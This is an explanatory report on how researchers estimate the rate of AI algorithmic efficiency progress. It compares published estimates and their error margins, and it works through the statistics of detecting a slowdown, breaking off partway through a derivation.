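# Detecting a slowdown in noisy estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency progress

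## What is algorithmic efficiency, and what would a slowdown look like?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that repeatedly adjust its internal settings (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Over the years they have found better ways to do this, such as new network designs, better rules for making the adjustments and cleaner training data. A method from 2024 can therefore match a result from 2020 with a fraction of the arithmetic. Commonly cited estimates of the yearly reduction in computation range from about threefold, in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), to about sixfold, in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, with wide margins of error. There is little doubt that the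 reduction is large, but it is harder to tell whether efficiency is still improving as fast as it used to.

### Compute, gains and effective compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Ho and colleagues took 10^25 FLOP as the training compute of a leading model in early 2024.

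The best-known demonstration of rising efficiency comes from image recognition. AlexNet, a neural network, was the state of the art in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount this result in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

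Researchers measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older reference algorithm's compute would have to grow to match the newer algorithm's performance. An innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss (a model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better) has a gain of 2. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain more generally as a function f, where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the reference algorithm with compute C. If the reference algorithm needs 10^22 FLOP and f equals 8 at that point, the new one needs 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP. They make the gain a function of C because it can differ between small and large training runs.

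Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, a 10^24 FLOP training run in 2022, using algorithms eight times as efficient as those of 2020, amounts to 8 × 10^24 effective FLOP by 2020 standards. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute, on which better software shifts the whole line to the left. As Epoch AI points out, the efficiency gain is the same at every capability level only if the old and new lines are parallel.

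Estimates of "algorithmic" progress usually include gains from better data, because most studies compare whole models, and newer models learn from better data as well as with better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by training small models on every combination of yearly model recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better model recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. They measured performance on fairly easy question-answering tests and at a scale about a million times below the leading models, so the split may differ at the frontier. Still, a slowdown in "algorithmic" progress could well be a slowdown in data curation. Ho and colleagues cannot separate data from methods in their estimates, and they leave out post-training, the later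 stage that shapes how a model reasons and behaves.

### Three ways to write the same speed

The doubling time is how long algorithmic improvement alone takes to double effective compute. For example, if developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months (Erdil and Besiroglu, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022).

If efficiency has a doubling time of T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months and 2^(12/T) in a year. The natural logarithm of this yearly factor is the yearly log growth, 12·ln 2/T, or about 8.3/T. A yearly factor of F corresponds to a doubling time of T = 12·ln 2/ln F.

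| Doubling time (months) | Yearly factor | Yearly log growth | Factors of ten per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 5.7× | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4.0× | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2.8× | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 2.0× | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 1.4× | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Authors use these units interchangeably. For example, Epoch AI describes the same improvement in AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 as 1.49× a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 factors of ten a year.

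Log growth is the safest unit for comparing speeds, because "twice as fast" means twice the log growth, not twice the yearly factor. The two are easy to confuse. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes efficiency on ImageNet as improving at about twice the rate of Moore's law (the long-running improvement in computer chips). It puts Moore's law at 1.5× a year and efficiency at 3× a year, but doubling the log growth of 1.5× gives 1.5 squared, or 2.25× a year.

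Log growth rates can also be added, unlike doubling times. Ho and colleagues separately estimate how fast models get more out of each parameter (parameter efficiency) and each piece of training data (data efficiency). Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of data, so the two growth rates sum to the growth rate of effective compute. The doubling time T of effective compute is therefore given by 1/T = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data). For example, if parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute doubles every 8.

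### What counts as a slowdown

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the yearly log growth of algorithmic efficiency or, equivalently, a lasting rise in its doubling time. Two other things can be mistaken for a slowdown.

Absolute compute savings can shrink even when algorithmic progress is steady. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, from 10^22 FLOP to 5 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^21, the second year saves half as much compute as the first. A loss curve can also flatten under steady progress, because each further doubling of effective compute lowers loss by less.

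The other is a decline in algorithms' share of total progress. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of models into the parts due to scale and to better algorithms. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one step at a time) to a 2016 model of the same family. Between a 2018 transformer, the design behind today's language models, and DeepMind's Gopher in 2021, they accounted for about 13%. A drop like this could mean that algorithmic innovation has slowed, but it can also happen because compute is growing faster. If algorithms and physical compute each improve threefold a year, algorithms supply half of the log growth in effective compute. If compute growth then rises to fivefold a year, Epoch AI's figure for leading language models since 2020, the share of algorithms drops to 41% even though they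 are improving at the same rate. Ho and colleagues prefer this explanation. They found a real decline in innovation less convincing because their estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress showed no clear drop after the transformer arrived.

Many AI forecasts assume that algorithmic progress will not slow, so detecting a slowdown matters beyond specialists. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for algorithms, round the product down to 10, and extend it for a decade to reach a ten-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Ten years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year contribute a factor of about 59,000. At 2× a year they would contribute about 1,000, making the forecast nearly 60 times lower. Genewein and colleagues stress the uncertainty, and argue that widespread automation of cognitive work stays plausible even if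 the trends hold for only five more years. Regulators also have a stake, because rules that apply to models above a certain training compute become less effective as efficiency rises. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such thresholds must then be lowered, and that compute-based rules would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress at the upper end of current estimates could cut the compute for a given capability 10- to 100-fold by 2030. That is on the cautious side, since sixfold a year, the top of the range it cites, compounds to about 1,300-fold over four years.

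Some forecasters let the rate of progress vary. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, the growth rate of software efficiency rises with research spending and can fall as efficiency increases and the easy discoveries run out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar equation, with the compute used for experiments as the input. In equations like these, if discoveries get harder, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate only while the research input also grows exponentially. If the input grows half as fast, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too. In its summary of the 2024 study that many forecasters draw on, Epoch AI said it was unclear whether the historical rate would continue.

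### A slowdown that disappears in the error

Suppose that reaching a fixed loss takes 10^22 FLOP in 2020, 8 times less (1.25 × 10^21) in 2022, and a further 4 times less (about 3.1 × 10^20) in 2024. The 8-fold fall is three doublings of efficiency in 24 months, so the doubling time is 8 months. The 4-fold fall is two doublings in the next 24 months, so the doubling time rises to 12 months. Yearly log growth in efficiency drops by a third, from 1.04 to 0.69. This is a clear slowdown by the definition above, and a forecaster who kept using the older rate would be badly wrong within a few years.

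If each of the three compute figures is wrong by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, a ratio of two of them can be off by up to a factor of 4. A factor-of-2 error is plausible because, as Epoch AI notes, people who estimate these trends often do not know how much compute went into a model.

| Interval | Measured fall in compute | Doubling time | Possible fall | Possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
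| 2020–2022 | 8× | 8 months | 2× to 32× | 24 to 4.8 months |
| 2022–2024 | 4× | 12 months | 1× to 16× | no progress to 6 months |

The ranges overlap almost entirely. An error in the 2022 figure matters most, because that figure ends one interval and begins the next. If the true figure for that year were 1.77 × 10^21, only 1.4 times the measured one, compute would have fallen 5.7-fold in each interval and progress would have been steady. If it were 2.5 × 10^21, compute would have fallen 4-fold and then 8-fold, and progress would have sped up.

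The table shows worst cases. Researchers more often report a confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Ho and colleagues' doubling time of about 8 months, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Comparing two such intervals by eye is a crude test for a change, because they can overlap somewhat even when the change is real. It is better to calculate an interval for the change itself. In the example, the measured change is one fewer doubling in 2022–2024 than in 2020–2022. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped and stay within a factor of 2 about 95% of the time, the 95% interval for that change runs from 3.4 fewer doublings to 1.4 more.

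With data from more than three dates, analysts usually look for a trend break, a date at which the slope of a trend changes. They fit one straight line through all the points (on a logarithmic scale, so that steady growth is straight), then fit two lines that meet at some date, and compare how well each version fits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, applied this method to loss figures that OpenAI had released and placed a break in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times faster. That break was a speedup in loss, but the method would work equally well for a slowdown in efficiency. A line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, so the improvement in fit has to be larger than noise would produce to be evidence of a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*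 found that a single line best fitted an index built from one coding benchmark, although other measures had sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. The first is a false alarm, which means detecting a change when the pace was steady. With the errors assumed above, steady progress would produce an apparent slowdown at least as large as the one in the example about one time in five. Analysts usually require strong enough evidence to limit false alarms to one in twenty cases where progress is steady.

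A stricter standard also misses more real changes. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. If the slowdown from 8 to 12 months were real, a test using the usual standard and three measurements of this quality would detect it about one time in eight. To detect it four times in five, the typical error in each compute figure would have to fall from about 40% to about 11%.

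## How is the rate of progress estimated, and how wide are the error margins?

The worked example above used invented errors. Real errors depend on how researchers estimate the rate of progress, and they have used four main methods. The oldest is an experiment in which researchers retrain old and new models to the same level of performance and count the arithmetic operations each one needs. The other three are statistical methods that divide the yearly improvement in performance by the improvement from added compute. When the divisor is small and poorly known, the estimated rate varies widely, and this accounts for much of the width of the published intervals.

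### Retraining to a fixed target

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They took open-source versions of well-known designs, trained most of them from scratch with close to standard settings, and counted the passes through the training images (epochs) each needed to reach the target. They then calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image, the images per epoch, and the number of epochs.

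GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet in 2014, and the best design needed 25 times less by 2018. EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less in 2019 because it trained for 22 times fewer epochs and used half as much compute in each. Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" gives no confidence interval. It uses one training result per design, and the uncertainty comes mostly from choices about how to train. AlexNet ran for 90 epochs but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have reduced the estimated efficiency gain from 44-fold to 30-fold and made the doubling time about a tenth longer. The learning-rate schedule, which controls how large an adjustment each training step makes, mattered more. The standard schedule cuts the rate sharply every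 30 epochs, and many newer designs hit the target accuracy at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Smoothing the schedule often made these designs look two to four times more efficient, with about the same final accuracy. If the overall gain were two to four times smaller than 44-fold, the doubling time would be 19 to 24 months.

The same method gave very different rates for different tasks. The compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 image model, fell 10-fold in four years, close to the AlexNet pace. In translation, the transformer matched a 2014 model three years later with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. Efficiency rose even faster in the games of Go and Dota 2, although Hernandez and Brown cautioned that the game figures reflect single research groups over a year or less. The difference between the doubling times for images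 and translation, 16 months and six months, is larger than the slowdown in the worked example.

The method also measures progress towards a target only after some model has reached it, so it leaves out the improvement that AlexNet itself made in 2012. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate was too low.

### A scaling law with a time term

Two years later, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu used published ImageNet results for 124 models instead of retraining any. They collected the date, accuracy, number of training images and compute for each model. Most papers did not state the compute, so they worked it out from each model's design and training length.

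Accuracy improves in a regular way as compute and data grow, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a law with an extra term for the year, so that a newer model could do better with the same resources. Accuracy in their equation depends on a compute budget and a data budget. The compute budget, in logarithms, is

effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

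In the fitted equation, a year of progress adds 0.159 and a doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as about one and a half doublings of compute, so the doubling time is about eight months. The published figure, 8.95 months, is an average over many refits of the equation.

Those refits also give the error margin, through a procedure called the bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, refits the equation, and does this many times. The spread of the answers indicates how much the result depends on which models were in the dataset. The 95% interval ran from 3.55 to 25.40 months, or about 10× to 1.4× a year.

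The ends of that interval are uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted their parameters only 100 times, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme results. They also found that 2% to 5% of refits, roughly the share that a 95% interval leaves out, landed on a quite different solution that fitted the data about equally well.

Hernandez and Brown had found a doubling time of 16 months on the same benchmark over nearly the same decade. Erdil and Besiroglu put much of the difference down to the choice of target. An easy target favours old models, because they can reach it with a little scaling up, whereas they may be almost unable to reach a hard one at any size. To illustrate this, they estimated how fast the compute needed for different targets had fallen, this time measuring accuracy by a model's single best guess. Compute halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy,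 every 5.4 months for 84%, and every three weeks for 88%. The last figure, about 250,000-fold a year, is an artefact of estimating how much compute early methods would need for a result far beyond them.

They also assumed a single rate of progress for the whole decade. Separate yearly rates would have been more realistic, but most of their models came from the later years and the yearly estimates would have been too noisy. They warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant, because they could not tell from their data.

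### The same approach for language models

Ho and colleagues carried this method over to language in 2024. They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D grow. They then let both terms shrink with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

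A and B are constants. The exponents α and β describe how quickly loss falls as N and D grow, while p and q describe how quickly it falls each year with N and D fixed. The original law also had a floor, the loss that no model could avoid. Ho and colleagues dropped it from their main equation because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and adding it back made little difference.

The yearly log growth is p/α for parameter efficiency and q/β for data efficiency, and effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. In the version of the study that appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the fitted values are α = 0.083, β = 0.030, p = −0.001 and q = 0.038. With these values, parameter efficiency hardly changed, the log of data efficiency grew by about 1.27 a year, and effective compute doubled about every 6.6 months. The median doubling time over the bootstrap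 refits is 6.1 months. The weakest part of the estimate is β, which is small and has a 90% interval of 0.020 to 0.050. Changing only β to either end of that interval gives doubling times of 4.4 and 10.9 months.

The data came from three standard tests of next-word prediction, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 (both built from Wikipedia) and Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers published between 2012 and 2023, and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 had all the information the equation needs. They kept at most three models per paper, because models from the same paper tend to be similar and including more of them would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

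They tried 15 structures for the equation, which differed in whether progress acted on parameters, data or both, whether each benchmark had its own constants or exponents, and whether the exponents could drift over time. They fitted each structure with six strengths of a penalty that discourages extreme coefficients, for a total of 90 specifications. To compare them, they left out one model at a time, refitted the equation and checked how well it predicted the missing result. Their preferred specification gives each benchmark its own A and B but uses one rate of progress for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. A slightly more accurate specification had two more parameters and no single rate of progress.

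In the first version of the study, the preferred specification gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.4×). When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten specifications that predicted best, the median fell only slightly, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. A 1.5-month doubling time is a 256-fold gain every year, and Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the very fast end of their ranges.

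### Why the interval widened

The abstract of the NeurIPS version, from later the same year, still gives about 8 months, but it replaces the earlier 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. This seems odd at first, since a 90% interval from the same data should be narrower than a 95% one.

| Doubling time in months | First version, 95% | NeurIPS version, 95% | NeurIPS version, 90% |
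|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
| Pooled specifications | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) |

Most of the apparent widening comes from a change in which number the abstract reports. The earlier interval belongs to the preferred specification alone, and the later one to the pooled estimate. The pooled interval did also widen, and Ho and colleagues explain why in an appendix. The first version pooled the ten best combinations of structure and penalty. The NeurIPS version pooled different structures, each with its best penalty, to represent the disagreement between structures better. The new pool therefore includes structures that predicted the held-out results less well. (The main text labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix call it a 90% interval, which fits the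 other figures.)

Ho and colleagues also rechecked the data and corrected errors, which helps explain why the preferred estimate fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, a value well inside the original interval. But the log growth rate rose by more than a third, from 0.99 to 1.36 a year, with about the same number of models covering the same years. Anyone comparing the two versions could mistake this revision for a change in the pace of progress.

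Other reasonable choices, tested in the NeurIPS appendices, change the estimated doubling time. The preferred specification measures training data, D, by the size of the dataset. If D instead counts every word fragment a model sees, including repeats, the median doubling time falls to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22.0. Under the more realistic assumption that each repeat counts for less, it is 3.4 months (0.9 to 10.9). Both calculations leave out about 100 models whose papers did not give the number of epochs. When Ho and colleagues assumed a single epoch for those models, the version with discounted repeats gave 5.8 months, close to the main result. Other checks changed the estimate less. For instance, allowing for differences in vocabulary size gave 5.5 months, and modelling the resemblance between models from the same paper gave 4.5.

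Ho and colleagues also tried a direct comparison, closer to the AlexNet study's method. They found later models that matched the loss of an earlier one and fitted a line to the compute each had used. The doubling time was 11.7 months for models matching Megatron-LM, from 2019, and 16.6 months for those matching the later ALiBi. Both are longer than the main estimate but well inside the pooled interval. They preferred the full equation because the direct method depends on the choice of reference model and on a few later matches.

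### Regression on a capability index

Next-word prediction on Wikipedia is a narrow measure of what current models can do, and newer benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two. Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* study of December 2025 therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a single capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is an S-shaped function of slope × (capability − difficulty), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with a different numerical scale and continuously updated data.

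The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so Epoch AI could then compare capability with both. It assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b the quality of the algorithms. The first step was to estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, so that algorithms stay fixed while compute varies. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. The second step was to calculate b for each leading model and see how fast it rose. It rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute each year.

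The range around this estimate is 1× to 50×, and the differences between model families are about as large as the statistical uncertainty. With the k of the first Llama family (0.18), the gain is 5× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 10×. With Llama 2 (0.20) it is 4× (1× to 10×), and with Llama 3.1 (0.12) it is 20× (7× to 50×). Each family has only four models. A low k raises the estimate in two ways, by increasing both the share of progress that the method credits to algorithms and the amount of compute equivalent to that progress. Epoch AI was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it.

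In its appendix C, Epoch AI repeated the estimate with other choices. Including distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of larger ones, brought in a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and gave about 5× a year. Estimating k from every model with a known training compute gave k = 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×). This version probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gain from algorithms is attributed to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20× (7× to 40×). The estimates from essentially one dataset therefore range from 1.0 to 3.0 a year in natural-log growth.

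Epoch AI also looked for the savings directly. It sorted models into bands of similar capability. In each band, it started with the first model whose compute was known and picked out later models that used less compute than any before them. Where at least three models qualified, it fitted a line. Ten bands gave yearly reductions in compute from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The bands overlap, so these estimates are far from independent. Holding compute fixed and tracking the rise in capability gave a median of about 0.4 units a year, compared with 0.3 from the main method.

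The direct checks support little more than the order of magnitude, because any method that draws a line through a few neighbouring releases will occasionally pick up pairs that imply extreme rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Over a full year, that rate would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Epoch AI trusted its main estimate slightly more than these checks.

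### Working back from time horizons

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months. In an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used this trend to estimate algorithmic progress. The logic is the same as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of the capability score:

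growth of algorithmic efficiency = (growth of time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of training compute

All growth rates here are yearly log growth rates. The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The estimate is about 0.454, so doubling compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

A seven-month doubling time is a log growth of 1.19 a year. Dividing this by the elasticity, 0.454, gives 2.62, the growth in effective compute that would explain the trend. The final estimate of algorithmic progress is 1.265 a year, or 3.5×, so physical compute must account for about 1.35, or nearly fourfold growth a year. The estimate is thus the difference between two larger numbers, and it is sensitive to the elasticity. With the same growth in physical compute, an elasticity of 0.40 would give about 5× a year, and 0.50 would give about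 2.8×.

The published 95% interval for log growth is 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9× to 37× a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker obtained it by resampling METR's data 10,000 times and drawing a slightly different elasticity each time. The interval extends much further on the fast side, as one would expect when dividing by an uncertain elasticity. It still may not capture all the uncertainty about the elasticity, which they estimated from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does.

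This study and Epoch AI's both include Llama 3.1, the family that gave the outlying k in Epoch AI's estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker noticed that the benefit of compute levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained the small, medium and large Llama 3 models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. The researchers corrected for this by counting only the compute that a model with the ideal balance of size and data would have needed to reach the same loss, which improved the fit. This kind of imbalance could also partly explain the low k in Epoch AI's study, which made no such correction.

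Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call their figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate and note that it closely matches the 2024 language-model result. The match is weak confirmation, because their interval, 1.9× to 37×, would include almost any published figure. The method's inclusion of post-training gains, which the 2024 study left out, is more useful than the match.

### Sampling error and disagreement

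The table converts all these results to yearly factors. It leaves out rates inferred from falling prices or from how quickly smaller models catch up, which measure something different.

| Study | Data | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models, 2012–2019, retrained | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 124 published image models, to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4×–10× (95%) |
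| Ho and colleagues, first version | Language models, 2012–2023, preferred specification | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.4× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Same, ten best specifications | 2.9× | 1.6×–256× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | Same, preferred specification | 3.9× | 1.8×–32× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | Same, pooled across structures | 3.0× | 1.4×–130× (90%) |
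| Epoch AI | Capability index, models from 2023 on | 6× | 1×–50× (range over three model families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9×–37× (95%) |

The intervals reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling error arises because a study includes only some of the models it could have included. The bootstrap measures this error, which shrinks with more data. Estimates also disagree because they use different tasks, targets, equations and periods, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce that disagreement. The 1.8×–6.4× interval for the first language-model estimate is almost entirely sampling error. The pooled intervals also include disagreement between specifications, and Epoch AI's range adds disagreement between model families.

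A rate of 3× a year lies inside every interval in the table, but the studies are not fully independent. Ho led both the 2024 language study, which Erdil and Besiroglu co-authored, and the 2025 index study. The language study took its approach from the image study. The two 2025 estimates both use Llama 3.1, and the time-horizon estimate uses training-compute figures that Epoch AI compiled. One wrong assumption about the returns to compute could therefore shift several estimates at once, and the intervals would not reflect that error.

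The clearest comparison of methods comes from ImageNet, where two studies covered the same benchmark over nearly the same years. One found a doubling time of 16 months and the other about 9. In log growth that is 0.52 against 0.93 a year, so changing the method almost doubled the measured speed. The yearly factors in the table therefore cannot serve as a time series. They rise from 1.7× to about 3× to 6× over successive periods, but the task, the method and the treatment of post-training also changed, so the rise is poor evidence of acceleration. A lower figure from a new study would be equally poor evidence of a slowdown.

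Within a single study the position is better than the intervals suggest, because some errors affect early and late years alike. Take Epoch AI's scale, on which the capability of leading models has risen by about 0.55 a year, and suppose that compute grows at 1.5 a year in log terms. Algorithmic progress is then 0.55/k − 1.5. If the yearly rise in capability fell to 0.45 while compute kept growing as before, the three possible values of k would give the following:

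| k | Log growth before | Log growth after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.168 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 34% |
| 0.12 | 3.08 | 2.25 | 27% |

The estimated rate of progress varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on k, but the estimated size of the slowdown varies much less. Uncertainty about k therefore hinders measuring the rate more than detecting a change in it, provided that k stays constant over time. Errors that differ from year to year do not cancel out. For example, if developers stop disclosing compute and outside estimates for recent models are too high, algorithmic progress will appear to slow even if its pace is steady.

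## Has anyone tested for a slowdown, and could the test have found one?

Only one published study has tested whether progress in algorithmic efficiency changed pace. Ho and colleagues split their record of language models into an earlier and a later period and compared the rates of progress. They found no slowdown but warned that the test was weak. A rough calculation from their error margin suggests that if progress had stopped completely halfway through the record, the test would have had about a one in eight chance of detecting it.

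### The before-and-after test

Ho and colleagues fitted a single rate of progress to models from 2012 to 2023. To test whether the rate had changed, they added a dummy variable that equals 0 for models published before a chosen year and 1 for the rest. This let the fitted doubling time differ between the two periods. They ran the test with each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff.

Estimated progress was faster in the later period at every cutoff. The difference was very pronounced at 2017 and usually marginal at the other dates. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but that smaller changes remained possible because the approach was "statistically under-powered". The NeurIPS version of the study repeats the test and the warning in the same words.

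Agreement among the five cutoffs is closer to one piece of evidence than five, because moving the cutoff by a year only reassigns the models published in that year. With evenly spaced data, the estimated changes at neighbouring cutoffs would have a correlation above 0.95. Even if progress were perfectly steady, the period after the cutoff would come out faster at all five cutoffs about one time in three.

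The test also can't show whether progress slowed after 2023, because the data end that year. It does little to check even the last few years of the data, because its latest cutoff is the start of 2020. If the rate had halved at the start of 2022, the average rate over 2020–2023 would have fallen by only about a quarter, and the test would have had to detect that smaller change.

Ho and colleagues also tested some equations that let the scaling exponents drift over time, so that the pace of progress could vary. This is an indirect check for a slowdown. These equations explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in held-out results, against about 91% for their preferred equation, which assumes a constant rate. The preferred equation did slightly better, but the difference is too small to be much evidence that the pace was constant.

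### Why the falling share is not a slowdown

In the study, algorithms' share of the improvement between models fell from about 41% for an early pair to about 13% for a later one, which at first looks like a slowdown. Ho and colleagues calculated these shares with Shapley values, a technique from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They used the fitted equation to calculate how much each factor (more parameters, more data, better use of parameters, better use of data) lowered the predicted perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Each factor's effect depends on which others are already in place, so the method averages over the possible orders of adding them.

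The shares cannot show a slowdown because they come from the fitted equation, which assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. If innovation had slowed in 2018, the equation would have averaged the fast and slow years into one rate and used that rate to divide up the improvement. The shares depend on how far apart in time two models are, how much larger the later one is, and whether a shortage of parameters or of data accounts for more of the loss.

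The later pairs in the first version of the study show that algorithms' share of an improvement is a poor measure of how fast algorithms are progressing. Starting from the 2018 transformer, algorithms accounted for about 5% of the improvement to GPT-2, 7% to GPT-3 and 13% to Gopher. GPT-2 was a big jump in scale only about a year after the starting model, which left algorithms little time to contribute. That is a simpler explanation for the rising share than a sharp pickup in innovation after 2019.

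Ho and colleagues likewise attribute the long-run fall to faster growth in compute, which began around 2018, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, told MIT's computer science and AI lab that "this doesn't necessarily imply that algorithmic innovations have been slowing down."

Their figures for compute growth fit this account. They report average growth of 9% a year between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3, compared with 2% between the 2012 recurrent network and GPT-2. Compute itself doubled roughly every six months, so these cannot be its growth rates, but they make sense as growth in its logarithm. Either way, growth was about 4.5 times as fast for the later pair. Algorithms' share fell from about 25% for the earlier pair to 7% for the later one. If algorithms advanced at a fixed rate, scale would have had to grow about 4.2 times as fast to produce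 that drop. The equation assumes the fixed rate, so the agreement is unsurprising, but it does confirm that scaling alone can account for the fall.

Ho and colleagues also considered two rival explanations in which innovation really did slow. One is that the transformer was a pivotal invention and later advances have mattered less. The other is a gradual, long-term decline in the rate of innovation. They doubted both because, when they split the data at 2018, progress was if anything slightly faster afterwards. The strength of the case against a real slowdown therefore depends on whether that split test could have detected one.

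### How large a slowdown could the test have found?

Ho and colleagues did not quantify the power of their test, but it can be approximated from their published interval. If n data points are spread evenly over a record that runs from time 0 to time 1, and they scatter around a straight line with random errors of typical size σ, the average slope has a standard error (the typical size of its estimation error) of σ·√(12/n).

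Now let the slope change at a fraction τ of the way through, with the two lines meeting at that point. Most of a bend in a line can be imitated by a straight line with a slightly different slope, and only the remainder helps to reveal the bend. The remainder has a mean square of τ³(1−τ)³/3, which gives the slope change a standard error of σ·√(3/n) / (τ(1−τ))^(3/2). Dividing this by the standard error of the average slope leaves a factor that does not depend on n or σ:

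0.5 × (τ(1−τ))^(−3/2)
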